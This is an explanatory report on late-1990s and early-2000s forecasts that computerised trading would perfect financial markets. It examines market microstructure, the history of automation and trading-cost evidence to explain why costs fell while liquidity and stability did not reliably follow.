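# Forecasts that automated trading would perfect financial markets: why they failed and what forecasters can learn

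## What a perfect market would be, and how trading was automated

In a financial market, people trade claims on future income, such as company shares, bonds, and contracts whose value depends on them. For most of the history of stock exchanges, they traded face to face or by telephone. Between roughly 1970 and 2010, computers took over most of the work, at first only carrying orders, and later matching buyers with sellers and choosing when and at what price to trade. From the mid-1990s to about 2005, prominent finance scholars made what this report calls the perfection forecast, that computers and cheap trading would bring real markets close to the frictionless market of economic theory, with trading costs near zero, correct prices and no needless instability. Trading did become far cheaper, but prices still swing widely and crashes still happen. Whether the forecast failed depends on what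 a perfect market is in that theory.

### How a share changes hands

Take one invented stock. The company will pay a dividend of 2 per share next year, investors expect the dividend to grow by 3% a year indefinitely, and given the risk they want a return of 5% a year. The share's *fundamental value* is what it is worth given the income it will pay, discounted for time and risk. For a payment D that grows at a steady rate g, with a required return r, the sum of all the discounted payments comes to

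V = D / (r − g) = 2 / (0.05 − 0.03) = 100.

Nobody observes this number. Next year's dividend is fairly easy to estimate, but r and g are guesses about decades to come, so people can argue for years over whether a price is right.

An exchange keeps an *order book* for the stock, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted:

| Price | Shares | Side |
|---|---|---|
| 100.20 | 700 | sell |
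| 100.10 | 500 | sell |
| 100.05 | 300 | sell (best ask) |
| 99.95 | 300 | buy (best bid) |
| 99.90 | 500 | buy |
| 99.80 | 700 | buy |

The gap of 0.10 between the best bid and the best ask is the *bid-ask spread*. Someone who buys a share and immediately sells it loses 0.10, although the company has not changed. Many of the waiting orders come from *market makers*, traders who offer both to buy and to sell and earn their income from the spread. A market maker who buys at 99.95 and sells at 100.05 earns 0.10. But if the seller has learned that the share is worth only 98, the market maker who pays 99.95 loses 1.95, about what twenty ordinary round trips earn. The spread therefore has to cover losses to better-informed traders as well as the cost of clerks and machines, and automation reduces the cost of clerks and machines much more directly than it reduces those losses.

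*Depth* is the number of shares waiting at each price. A buyer who wants 1,000 shares immediately takes 300 at 100.05, 500 at 100.10 and 200 at 100.20, pays 100.105 on average, and leaves the best ask at 100.20. The effect of an order on the price is called *price impact*, and for a pension fund with a very large order it usually matters more than the spread. *Liquidity* is the general term for how cheaply, quickly and in what size one can trade without moving the price.

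*Arbitrage* means buying what is underpriced and selling what is overpriced to profit when the prices correct. If a buyer on a second exchange bids 100.15 for the invented stock, a trader can buy it on the first exchange at 100.05, sell it on the second, and keep 0.10 a share. Repeating the trade pulls the two prices together. Buying the stock at 90 in the belief that it is worth 100 is also arbitrage in the broad sense, but it is profitable only if other traders come to agree.

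*Volatility* is how much a price varies over a given period, usually measured as the standard deviation of its returns. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% and one day's return has no bearing on the next, annual volatility over 252 trading days is 1% × √252, or about 16%. A *crash* is a sudden and very large fall, and it can happen without any news. The order book holds bids for 1,500 shares, so an order to sell 1,600 at any price would use them all up, and the last 100 would sell to any stray bid below, perhaps at 60. A *flash crash* is a very fast collapse that largely reverses within minutes or hours, as would happen here if buyers soon returned and the price climbed back to 100.

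### Four properties that people run together

In a theoretical frictionless market, anyone can trade any amount at the going price without paying a fee or a spread and without moving the price. Anyone can borrow freely, or sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less, and information costs nothing. Economists have attributed several other virtues to such a market, and people speaking loosely of "perfect markets" treat them all as one. It helps to distinguish four of them.

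Low trading costs are the simplest feature of a perfect market and the easiest to measure. *Informational efficiency* is the degree to which prices already reflect available information. In a fully efficient market, nobody can profit by trading on that information. The usual test concerns public information, as *Fragmentation and inefficiencies in US equity markets* notes in its review of the theory. A stronger version adds what insiders know. A *complete market* is one in which people can buy or sell every risk separately, an idea that Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu worked out in the 1950s. In a *stable* market, prices move no more than news about value warrants, and disturbances die out instead of growing.

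A market can have any one of these properties and lack another. Suppose the invented stock, worth 100, trades with a best bid of 139.99 and a best ask of 140.01. Trading costs almost nothing, but every buyer overpays by about 40. A small, rarely traded company might instead have a bid of 95 and an ask of 105 around a value of 100. Its price is right on average, but buying a share and selling it again at those quotes loses 10.

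A market can also be efficient without being complete, or complete without being efficient. Say the company has one factory, beside a river, and the share price of 100 correctly reflects the chance of a flood. A shareholder who wants to keep the shares but not the flood risk can't do so unless somebody sells a contract that pays out when the river floods. Conversely, a betting exchange might list a contract on every possible winner of an election, so that bettors can trade each outcome separately, but all the odds could be wrong.

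A steady price can also be wrong. If a government fund buys the stock whenever it dips below 100, the price will hardly move for a year, even if the company loses half its customers. A price can move sharply and still be accurate. If investors learn, correctly, that the dividend will grow by 2.5% a year instead of 3%, the value falls to 2 / 0.025 = 80. The price drops by a fifth, though no one has made a mistake. Growth of 3.25% would have put the value at about 114.

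Volatility alone does not show that prices are wrong. In an efficient market, traders price news as soon as it appears, and because news is a surprise, price changes look random. *Collective dynamics of stock market efficiency* describes them as random departures from earlier prices. Showing that some of the movement was needless takes evidence about value, such as the dividends companies went on to pay, or a price move that reverses when nothing has happened. A fall from 100 to 60 and back within twenty minutes is strong evidence, because sensible estimates of decades of income do not change and change back that quickly, whereas a lasting fall from 100 to 80 shows little on its own.

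People just as often make the opposite mistake, taking unpredictable returns as evidence that prices are right. Most tests of efficiency check whether anyone could have predicted returns. A stock worth 100 may trade at 140 and still be unpredictable from day to day, so passing the test is little evidence that the *level* of the price is right. *Fragmentation and inefficiencies in US equity markets* cites work by Eugene Fama, who named the efficient market hypothesis, and Kenneth French, which finds that the hypothesis largely holds for prices at intervals of twenty minutes or more. *Collective dynamics of stock market efficiency* cites as contrary evidence that returns are correlated over short periods and that extreme returns are more common than a bell curve predicts. The correlation is a departure from efficiency, but the extreme returns are weaker evidence, because news need not follow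 a bell curve.

### From the trading floor to the algorithm

In 1971 the economist Fischer Black asked whether a computer could replace the judgement of the specialist, the market maker whom the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) assigned to each stock. Foucault writes in *Algorithmic Trading* that trading there had changed little since 1792. Outside the NYSE, Grody and Levecq's *Past, Present and Future* (1993) traces the start of automation to 1969, when Instinet let brokers and institutions trade with each other anonymously by terminal, with automatic execution. In 1971 Nasdaq replaced a daily paper list of dealers' quotes with quotes on screens, though dealers still closed their trades by telephone. During the 1970s the NYSE began to send orders to its floor electronically, and Toronto built an electronic order book for 90 of its least active stocks. In 1975 Congress told the Securities and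 Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to help link the country's competing markets into a national system.

In the 1980s, computers began to carry out trading strategies. In *program trading*, a computer sends orders for a whole basket of stocks at once. One common use was index arbitrage: when the price of a contract on a stock index drifted from the price of the stocks in it, the program bought whichever was cheaper and sold the other. Program selling's role in the crash of October 1987 is disputed. The first two fully electronic futures exchanges, in Bermuda and New Zealand, opened in 1985. INTEX, the Bermuda exchange, matched orders strictly by price and time, much like a textbook market. But an electronic order book isn't liquid if few people use it, and INTEX closed in 1988, having never traded more than 200 to 300 contracts a day. Still, Grody and Levecq counted 28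 electronic futures and options markets founded between 1985 and 1993.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Bulls and Bears* (1990), a study for Congress, appeared as machines were moving from transmitting orders to matching and executing them. It acknowledged that no one was sure what the costs, benefits and risks of all-electronic markets would be. In the 1990s, electronic communication networks, private systems that matched customers' orders by computer, drew trading in Nasdaq stocks away from dealers. In 2001 US exchanges finished switching from fractions to decimals, which cut the smallest price step from a sixteenth of a dollar to one cent and let spreads narrow.

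Then came Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005 and brought into full effect in 2007. Its central rule works like this. If one exchange shows an ask of 100.05 for the invented stock, another exchange whose best ask is 100.10 may not simply fill a buyer's order at 100.10; it must send the order on or cancel it. The rule protects only the best price on each exchange, not the depth behind it, and only quotes that a computer can reach immediately and automatically. A quote that waited for a human on a trading floor therefore lost its protection. The NYSE opened its quotes to fully automated access in October 2006, and the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) shows how fast the rest followed:

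| NYSE-listed stocks | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of trading volume | 79.1% | 25.1% |
| Average time to fill a small order on the NYSE | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Trades per day, all venues | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average trade size | 724 shares | 268 shares |

These numbers describe speed and dispersal, and the SEC itself warned against reading them as proof that long-term investors were better or worse off.

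*High-frequency trading* is a newer form of algorithmic trading that depends on speed, with positions held for seconds or less. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) notes that US law has no precise definition, but the typical firm trades its own money, keeps its servers beside the exchange's, cancels most of its orders and tries to end the day with no open positions. Many such firms are market makers. They largely replaced the specialists on the exchange floor, and the specialists' formal duties to keep a market going disappeared. Regulators in mainland China count an account as high-frequency once it reaches 300 orders and cancellations in a second, or 20,000 in a day, as a committee of the country's fund industry association explained to Yicai in *中基协专业委员会详解A股量化交易* (2026). The committee said active US firms often exceed 10,000 a second.

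Early trading programs followed rules that people had written. Programs that use machine learning derive their own rules from past data. Since the early 2020s, traders have also tried using large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to turn news stories and company reports into signals to buy or sell. In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, devoted a section of a briefing for supervisors to artificial intelligence, citing its "extended use" in algorithmic trading.

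### How much trading algorithms do now

How much trading counts as automated depends heavily on the definition. EU law treats trading as algorithmic when a computer program determines any aspect of an order other than the venue it is sent to, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). Under that definition, a pension fund whose managers pick every stock by hand is trading algorithmically if a program splits its purchase into small orders over the afternoon. High-frequency trading is a much smaller category.

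The best-documented recent figure comes from India, where the National Stock Exchange publishes data on how orders reach it. At the end of February 2025, algorithms accounted for roughly 54% of trading in shares by value, according to an editorial in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper. Shares were the last segment in which algorithms overtook people, who still traded most of the value until the 2023–24 financial year. Algorithms had led in futures and options for most of a decade. In the financial year that began in April 2026, servers housed at the exchange produced a record 43.4% of share turnover, according to the summary in TradingQnA's *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026). Hardly anyone pays for such a server except to run a trading program, so the algorithmic share is probably at least that high.

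Estimates for the United States are less reliable. The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* puts automated trading at 60–73% of US share trading, 40–50% in Europe and over 70% in futures markets, but it attributes these figures to a 2022 central-bank survey, JP Morgan and Bloomberg without separating them. For high-frequency trading alone, estimates that the SEC collected in 2010 were typically half of US share volume or more, and WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* still gives just over half. That article's range for Europe, 24% to 43%, is the same one ESMA measured on 100 stocks in May 2013, as the law firm CMS reported in *ESMA* (2014), so it should not be treated as current.

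Lu (2026), in *华尔街的隐秘革命*, repeats a figure of 80% as talk among New York hedge funds and adds that the share was 15–20% a little over a decade ago. That earlier figure is hard to reconcile with the SEC's evidence, in which high-frequency firms alone accounted for about half by 2010. "Well over half" is a fair estimate for US shares today, and anything more precise is guesswork. None of these counts separates language models from other programs.

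Most of this trading also happens in places unlike the invented stock's tidy order book. More than half of US share volume now regularly trades off the exchanges, with dealers and on private venues, while the number of exchanges has grown from eight in 2005, not counting Nasdaq, to 17. Both figures come from the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), which proposes to abolish the 2005 order-routing rule on the ground that markets are now fast and connected enough to do without it. An SEC official expects the rule to be abolished in the first quarter of 2027, according to *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026). In Britain, only 27% of share trading by value went through central order books in October 2026, according to the financial regulator. Jakubowski (2026) reports this figure in *FCA*, along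 with the regulator's warning that firms now find it harder to judge how much liquidity there is.

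## What was forecast, by whom, and on what argument

The scholars who forecast perfect financial markets wrote about computers, cheap trading and finance theory, and hardly mentioned artificial intelligence. The researchers who wrote about *software agents*, programs that buy and sell on their owners' behalf, mostly expected price wars and instability. Both groups started from the expectation that computers would remove most of the friction from trade.

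### Fischer Black's automated exchange

In 1971 Fischer Black considered whether a computer could replace the specialist and concluded that, with a handful of changes, a network of computers could do the work of brokers, exchanges and dealers. He wrote that trading costs would fall sharply "without introducing any additional instability in stock prices" and without unfairness to small investors. He was describing what a good design could achieve, and he claimed only that automation need not make prices less stable. Kenneth Garbade and William Silber provided some historical support in 1978, when they found that the telegraph and the telephone had sped up the flow of information between markets and narrowed the gaps between their prices.

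In the last year of his life, Black returned to the subject in *Equilibrium Exchanges* (1995), which described how a frictionless exchange would work once everyone had adapted to it. Market orders, which trade at once at the best available price, and ordinary limit orders, which wait at a fixed price, would disappear. Traders would instead enter limit orders tied to an index, each with a chosen level of urgency. More urgent orders would move the price further, with no upper bound, so faster execution would always cost more. Dealers would lose money, and the exchange would have no specialists.

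This is probably because dealers need the spread to cover their losses to better-informed traders. If ordinary traders can trade directly with each other at the current price, they stop paying the spread, but informed sellers still trade with the dealers.

Black, the most careful of the optimists, described an exchange with no dealer's spread, where patient investors could trade almost for free. A pension fund that had to sell a large block within the minute would still pay heavily, and nobody would have the job of standing ready to buy from it. In the textbook frictionless market, by contrast, anyone can trade any amount without moving the price.

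### Merton's innovation spiral

Robert Merton, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for his work on pricing options, made a bolder claim in an October 1999 speech, a version of which had appeared in the magazine Risk that July. Merton (2000), in *Finance Theory and Future Trends*, called market completeness "a (nearly) achievable long-run goal" for real financial markets. He based this on finance theory's record as a guide to practice. In 1953 Kenneth Arrow had imagined securities that pay out only if a particular event occurs, but only to explain how markets share risk. Decades later, options and other derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset) made such securities into real products. Merton argued that over the previous 25 years, whenever theory implied that an instrument ought to exist and it did not, somebody had eventually created it.

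Merton used Taiwan to illustrate what he meant by completeness. Taiwan made a lot of electronics and no cars, so its economy depended heavily on one industry. A government that disliked this risk might once have built a car industry, at great expense. Merton proposed a contract instead, under which Taiwan would pay out the return on a worldwide portfolio of electronics companies and receive the return on a worldwide portfolio of car makers. It would owe money when electronics did well, which is when it could best afford to pay. Because the payments would depend on world portfolios, not Taiwan's own firms, the other party would have little reason to fear manipulation. He saw measuring and trading such risks as "a tough engineering problem, not one of new science".

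Five years later, in *The Design of Financial Systems* (2004), Merton and the economist Zvi Bodie described how markets would get there through an "innovation spiral" between banks and markets. A bank designs a contract for one customer. If the contract proves useful, other banks copy it, its terms become standard, and it starts to trade on an open market. Banks then use that market to offset the risks of the next, more specialised contract they sell. Their trades add volume, which lowers the cost of each further trade and makes still more contracts worth offering.

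Merton and Bodie's example was the market in Eurodollar futures, standard contracts on the interest rate that banks in London charged each other for dollar loans. Banks used the futures to hedge interest-rate swaps tailored to customers. This hedging made the futures a huge success. The plainer swaps then began to trade on markets too, which helped banks build more elaborate swaps. The limit of the spiral, they wrote, is "zero marginal transactions costs and dynamically complete markets". In a dynamically complete market, people can reproduce any payoff they want by repeatedly trading existing securities.

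Merton and Bodie argued that prices can behave as if trading were free, even though most investors will always pay to trade. Their example was the Black-Scholes formula, the standard method for valuing options, which assumes that people can trade continuously at no cost. Suppose the formula gives an option a value of 5.00. A private investor who tried to produce the same payoff by trading the underlying share might spend another 2.00 on commissions and spreads, while a large bank might spend 0.05. Because banks compete for the investor's business, the option sells for about 5.05. The price depends on the costs of the cheapest producer, so the private investor's high costs hardly matter. Merton and Bodie extended the argument to psychology, reasoning that new institutions would also offset much of the irrational behaviour of individuals.

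They concluded that in well-developed financial systems frictionless theory will be "approximately valid for asset prices and resource allocations" in the longer run, once institutions have had time to develop. They set no date, and they allowed that some behaviour might resist every institutional remedy. They attributed financial "incidents" and crises to faulty design and implementation, of the kind that engineers learn from when a bridge fails. These qualifications make the forecast hard to refute, because a defender can answer any badly wrong price, in 2008 or 2026, by saying that the institutions were not finished. Only the predictions about costs and the range of tradable risks give a direction of change that one can check year by year.

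### What Kurzweil predicted

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, is the only optimist here who centred his forecasts on machine intelligence. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains 147 predictions for 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he scored 115 of them as entirely correct. Nineteen are about business and economics, and three of those touch on trading or investment.

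Kurzweil predicted that at least half of all transactions would take place online. He marked this correct, citing currency trading and automated programs that split large orders into small pieces. He also predicted that the greatest gains would continue to be in the stock market, and marked this partially correct because an index of shares in 23 developed countries had returned a little over 20% in the decade, which is less than 2% a year. He expected talking assistants with animated personalities to help people find information and carry out transactions, and also marked this partially correct.

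None of the nineteen predictions concerns volatility, the accuracy of prices or crashes. Kurzweil wrote in 2010 that online transactions had made the financial industry fast and efficient and had greatly reduced its costs, but by then he was describing the present. He also graded his predictions generously. He scored a prediction of continuous economic expansion "despite occasional corrections" as correct, next to figures in which the US economy shrank by more than 2% in 2009.

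Kurzweil is much less cheerful about trading programs in a passage on his website. He claims that software was already initiating most decisions to buy and sell in the financial markets by the end of the 1980s, and he links the 1987 crash to the rapid interaction of such programs. The first claim is almost certainly an overestimate, since people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange still handled much of its trading in 2005. Kurzweil forecast more computing in finance and rising share prices, not perfect markets.

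### Software agents and price wars

In 1998 Jeffrey Kephart and colleagues at an IBM research centre in New York built a small artificial economy. Mark Ward described it that July in New Scientist, and his article is preserved in *agents on the net* (terry, 2000), an archived forum thread. Ten programs published information such as stock prices, ten acted as brokers that split it into pieces to sell, and 1,000 acted as customers. The brokers and customers reacted to price changes so quickly that price wars were constant. The publishers' profits swung wildly, and brokers often dropped customers who were no longer profitable to supply.

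Alexander Chislenko of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a separate model with very similar results. He compared controlling an economy full of agents to controlling a car at 500 miles an hour. Ward forecast more generally that booms and busts would become more frequent and more severe if agents came to run electronic commerce.

Ward argued that agents escape the restraints that normally slow an economy down, since they trade almost instantly, at next to no cost and over any distance. Merton's ideal market has the same properties. For Merton and Bodie, friction is what separates a real market from its equilibrium, so removing it brings the market closer. In the IBM model, friction also helps keep the market stable. Without the delays and costs that stop people from reacting to every change, each reaction provokes another, and the market may never settle. The two camps disagree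 mainly about this effect of friction, and falling costs alone cannot show which side is right, because both predicted them.

In *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, the IBM group (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) expected billions of agents to trade information with people and with each other, and warned against assuming that theories drawn from centuries of human markets would apply to them. They started from the old puzzle of why shops make a profit. If buyers can see every price, sellers of identical goods should undercut one another until the price equals the cost of production. Economists had explained the profits partly by the trouble of comparing prices. A program that takes twenty seconds to list about fifty combinations of bookseller and delivery option for one book, cheapest first, removes most of that trouble. Sellers then need programs of their own to keep up.

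In one of their simulations, five sellers offer the same good, which costs nothing to make. Buyers' maximum prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a fraction 1 − p of the buyers who see a price p will buy. A quarter of the buyers look at one seller at random, a quarter compare two, and half compare all five. If the sellers formed a cartel, they would all charge 0.50, which maximises p(1 − p), and each would earn a fifth of 0.25, or 0.05 per buyer in the market.

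Now let each seller's program set whatever price earns most at that moment, given the prices of the other four. The cheapest seller attracts a fifth of the buyers who look once, two fifths of those who compare two prices, and everyone who compares all five. That comes to 5% + 10% + 50% = 65% of the market. (Kephart and colleagues mention 80%, but only 65% reproduces the threshold they report.) Undercutting by a hair therefore pays, and the price slides. A seller who gives up and charges 0.50 keeps only the 5% of buyers who look nowhere else, and earns 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. Undercutting stops being worthwhile when

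0.65 × p(1 − p) = 0.0125, which gives p ≈ 0.0196.

Then one seller raises its price back to 0.50, the others undercut it, and prices fall again. Nothing else in the market has changed, and no program has made an error by its own criteria. Each program calculates only as far ahead as the next price change, so prices cycle endlessly between nearly zero and the monopoly price.

Five sellers using a different program, which picks prices at random according to the game-theoretic solution, earned 0.0129 each on average, about a quarter of what a cartel would have earned. That gap raised the question of whether programs that learn from experience could reach the cartel's price without any agreement between their owners. The IBM group was already studying how machine learning might raise sellers' profits.

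These results may not fully carry over to shares. The sellers in the model post take-it-or-leave-it prices and nobody buys in order to resell, whereas on a stock exchange buyers and sellers both submit orders and anyone can switch sides. The price wars also depend on what buyers care about. In *Price dynamics and quality in information markets* (2000), most pricing strategies led to large price cycles when buyers cared mainly about price, but every strategy led to a stable price when they cared about quality. Shares in a company are interchangeable, so they are nearer to the unstable case, though the analogy is loose. Nasdaq ran a closer test by simulating the switch to decimal prices with artificial traders, as did IBM itself in 2001, when its researchers had programs trade against people in a laboratory market.

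### Varian's condition and the central-bank economists

Hal Varian, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, came closest to a forecast about trading agents in financial markets specifically. In *Effect of the Internet on Financial Markets* (1998), he expected them to become common and judged this "unlikely to cause a problem unless there is significant specialization on one type".

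The reassuring half draws on the Iowa Presidential Market, where people traded shares that paid out in proportion to each candidate's popular vote in the 1988 US election. On the eve of the election, the prices implied 53.2% for George Bush, which was exactly his share, and 45.2% for Michael Dukakis, who got 45.4%. No opinion poll did as well, even though the traders were as biased as everyone else. Bush's supporters, for example, tended to overestimate his vote. The economists who ran the market traced its accuracy to a minority of "marginal traders", who kept placing orders close to the current price. They had about twice as much invested as the others and earned a much higher return. Whatever their politics, they sold their own candidate's shares when the price rose too high.

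The worrying evidence comes from a tournament that researchers linked to the Santa Fe Institute held in March 1990. Thirty programs traded with each other for a $10,000 prize funded by IBM. Todd Kaplan, a graduate student, won with a very simple program. It waited while the others made bids and offers, then took the deal when the bid and the ask came within 10% of each other.

The organisers then ran an evolutionary version, in which successful programs multiplied and unsuccessful ones died out. After 28,000 rounds, copies of Kaplan's program had almost taken over, and the market collapsed because no one was left to haggle. Continually supplying active bidders, at only 5 or 10% of the total, was enough to prevent this. Varian saw a similarity to index funds, which buy the whole market at whatever prices other people have set. He also pointed to 1987, when automatic selling by investors who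 followed the same protective rule may have misled other traders into thinking bad news had caused it.

Varian's condition therefore concerns the mix of programs in a market, and in the tournament a small minority of a different type changed the outcome. He did not estimate how likely real markets were to lose their variety, but he recommended transparency so that traders could tell mechanical orders from informed ones.

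A joint committee of central banks also published a report on electronic trading, in January 2001. Later that year, Allen, Hawkins and Sato, three economists who had taken part in its working group, gave their own views in *Electronic trading and its implications for financial systems*. They stated that they were not trying to predict outcomes, so their paper is better evidence of what informed people knew in 2001 than of what they expected.

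They reported that automated trading cost large investors in the US about 30% less, and that volatility in electronic markets was usually lower than in traditional ones or about the same. Most studies also found that prices reflected news faster. They took no firm position on liquidity. Electronic trading could gather scattered orders into one place or scatter them further, and it made liquidity much more mobile. In early 1998, for example, the electronic exchange Eurex took all the trading in futures on ten-year German government bonds from a London trading floor within about six months. They wrote that networks might in principle allow "more perfect" markets, but that the immediate results could be less benign.

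### Six premises

Leading economists of the period forecast that technology would perfect financial markets, not that AI would. Black, Merton, and Merton and Bodie wrote about computers, communications and finance theory, and none of them relied on machines that make their own judgements. Kurzweil wrote about AI but made no prediction about how well markets would work. Varian, Chislenko and the IBM group wrote about software agents but did not forecast perfection. Allen and colleagues mentioned "smart agents" only as a way of searching several trading systems for the best place to deal. Extending the economists' forecast to AI is natural, because a machine that can read, reason and trade looks even better able to reduce friction than a fast network.

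None of them set out the whole argument in one place, either. The six premises below are a reconstruction of what someone has to believe to conclude that cheap computing leads to a market with near-zero costs, correct prices and no needless instability.

1. *Automation lowers trading costs, and cheap trading means dependable liquidity.* All the optimists accepted that costs would fall. The step to liquidity comes from the innovation spiral, in which low costs attract volume and volume lowers costs further. "Dependable" is the demanding word, since it means that buyers are still there on a bad day. Black's exchange of 1995 offers no such comfort to a trader in a hurry.

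2. *Prices are wrong because information is costly, and machines remove that cost.* If it takes an analyst a week to study a small company, few analysts will bother, and its price may drift away from its fundamental value. A program that reads the accounts in a second makes every company worth studying. Varian cited the standard theory of the problem, by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, in which informed traders must earn enough to pay for their information. The optimist takes the cost to zero and infers that the errors in prices go to zero as well. Varian did not take that step.

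3. *Noise traders lose money and leave.* A *noise trader* is someone who trades on something other than information about fundamental value. Say a noise trader buys the invented stock at 110 because of a rumour, and sells at 100 once the rumour has died. The 10 goes to whoever sold at 110. Repeat this often enough and the money ends up with people or programs that know what the stock is worth, as it tended to do in the Iowa market. Faster and better-informed machines should speed the process up.

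4. *Whoever sees a wrong price trades until it is right.* On this premise arbitrage, in the broad sense of buying at 90 what is worth 100, goes on until the gap has closed. Merton and Bodie relied on the same pursuit of profit when they argued that competing banks would push an option's price towards the cost of producing it. For shares the premise needs more than knowledge. The program must have enough money, and enough time, to wait for other traders to agree.

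5. *The machines' errors are independent and cancel.* Suppose that 100 programs each estimate the value of the stock with a typical error of 10, and that the price is the average of their estimates. If the errors are independent, the price has a typical error of only 10/√100 = 1. If the correlation between any two programs' errors is 0.25, the typical error is about 5, and adding another thousand programs hardly reduces it. Nobody among the optimists defended independence. Merton and Bodie in fact expected professional investors' estimates to converge because they use similar data and methods, and they counted this in the theory's favour, since the standard model assumes that everyone holds the same beliefs. Varian's warning about specialisation points the other way.

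6. *Machines that each seek profit settle at the competitive equilibrium.* In a competitive equilibrium the price has fallen to the cost of supply, and nobody can gain by acting differently. "Price equals marginal cost", as Merton and Bodie put it. The premise needs the programs to settle somewhere, which the price-cutting sellers in the IBM simulation never did. It also needs the place where they settle to be the competitive one. A group of programs that all learned to charge 0.50 would be perfectly stable and would earn the profits of a cartel.

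The parts of the forecast depend on different premises. Low costs require only the first half of premise 1. Correct prices require roughly all of premises 2 to 5, because cheap information does little good if the people who have it can't afford to act on it or all make the same mistake. Stability depends mainly on dependable liquidity, independent errors and a settled equilibrium. The forecast could therefore be right about costs but wrong about prices and stability.

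### What each forecast implied

A dash in the table means that the forecast has no clear implication for that column.

| Forecast | Trading costs | Volatility | Price accuracy | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 1971 | Sharp fall | No increase because of automation | – | No added instability |
| Black, 1995 | No dealer's spread; urgent orders cost more | Urgent orders move prices, without limit | – | – |
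| Merton, 1999 speech | Low enough for nearly every risk to have a market | – | – | – |
| Merton and Bodie, 2004 | Towards zero for each further trade | In the long run, about what frictionless theory predicts | Approximately right in the long run | Occasional design failures, from which engineers learn |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | – (half of all transactions online) | – | – | – |
| IBM model and Chislenko, 1998 | Next to nothing | Constant price wars | Prices that do not settle | Booms and busts more frequent and more severe |
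| Kephart and colleagues, 2000 | Large fall in friction | Repeated cycles under some pricing programs | Prices between near cost and the monopoly level | – |
| Varian, 1998 | Continued fall | No problem while types of agent stay mixed | Good where careful traders set the price | Possible if one type of agent dominates |
| Allen and colleagues, 2001 | Lower | Lower or unchanged | News reaches prices faster; effect of scattered trading unclear | Uncertain, a reason for vigilance |

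## Trading costs fell, but liquidity can vanish under stress

Optimists and pessimists alike predicted cheaper trading, so the harder test of premise 1 is its second half, that cheap trading brings dependable liquidity.

### What the spread leaves out

The *quoted spread* is the gap between the best bid and the best ask in the order book. The *effective spread* is twice the gap between a trade's actual price and the midpoint of the bid and ask at that moment. For the invented stock, the quoted spread was 0.10 and the midpoint was 100. A buyer of 1,000 shares paid 100.105 on average, so the effective spread was 0.21.

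Researchers often measure price impact by how far the midpoint has moved in the direction of the trade five minutes later. Subtracting that from half the effective spread leaves the *realised spread*, which is roughly what the market maker earned:

half the effective spread = realised spread + price impact.

Suppose a market maker sells a share at 100.05 when the midpoint is 100. Five minutes later, the market maker has earned 0.02 if the midpoint is 100.03 and lost 0.03 if it is 100.08.

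A market can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another. Suppose the exchange allows smaller price increments for the invented stock, and traders respond by offering fewer shares at each price. The sell side of the book changes as follows, and the buy side mirrors it.

| Price | Shares for sale before | Shares for sale after |
|---|---|---|
| 100.01 | – | 100 |
| 100.05 | 300 | 100 |
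| 100.10 | 500 | 200 |
| 100.20 | 700 | 300 |
| 100.30 | – | 500 |

The quoted spread drops from 0.10 to 0.02. Someone who buys 100 shares now pays 1 above the midpoint in total, down from 5. A fund that buys 1,000 shares at once used to pay 105 above the midpoint and now pays 176, because it has to go up to 100.30 for the last 300 shares. Orders of up to 280 shares now cost less than before, and larger orders cost more.

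The fund could instead send ten orders of 100 and pay only 10 if sellers refill the best price each time. But the price may move while it waits, and other traders may spot the pattern and buy ahead of it. So a narrower spread can help or hurt a large investor, and only data on actual large trades can show which.

### Decimal prices and automatic quotes

US exchanges ran something close to this experiment when they switched to decimal prices in 2001. *Securities Markets* (2005), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), compared spreads on 300 matched pairs of NYSE and Nasdaq stocks in twelve sample weeks before the change and twelve after it, the last in November 2004. GAO also gathered the exchanges' own counts of displayed shares, and cost estimates from firms that analyse trades for pension and mutual funds.

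| | NYSE before | NYSE after | Nasdaq before | Nasdaq after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread (cents) | 15.39 | 4.18 | 16.96 | 5.39 |
| Effective spread (cents) | 13.36 | 5.05 | 15.66 | 6.48 |
| Shares shown at the best prices | 7,930 | 2,657 | 13,974 | 4,539 |
| Large investors' cost per share, Plexus Group (cents) | 33 | 15.5 | 25.7 | 14.4 |
| Large investors' cost per share, Abel/Noser (cents) | 6.9 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 4.7 |

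Displayed depth fell by two thirds, as it does at the best price in the invented example. The effective spread went from smaller than the quoted spread to larger, probably because more trades exceeded the small amount available at the best quote and were partly filled at worse prices. Even so, large investors' costs fell by between 30% and 53%, depending on who measured them and on which market. (Plexus's figures are much higher than Abel/Noser's partly because Plexus counts the cost of delay.) Funds had learned to split their orders, send the pieces electronically and use private venues that match large orders anonymously. Of the 23 investment firms GAO interviewed, 15 reported lower costs, five no change and three higher costs.

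GAO attributed only part of the fall in trading costs to decimal prices. Large investors' costs had begun to fall before the switch. The switch also came as the bubble in technology shares was deflating, and trading in a falling or soaring market is expensive under any rules. The same doubt applies to GAO's finding that the volatility of hourly price changes fell from 1.00% to 0.79% for the median NYSE stock. Higher commissions also offset some of the saving on spreads. They rose by about three cents a share on Nasdaq trades because dealers there began to charge openly for what the spread used to cover.

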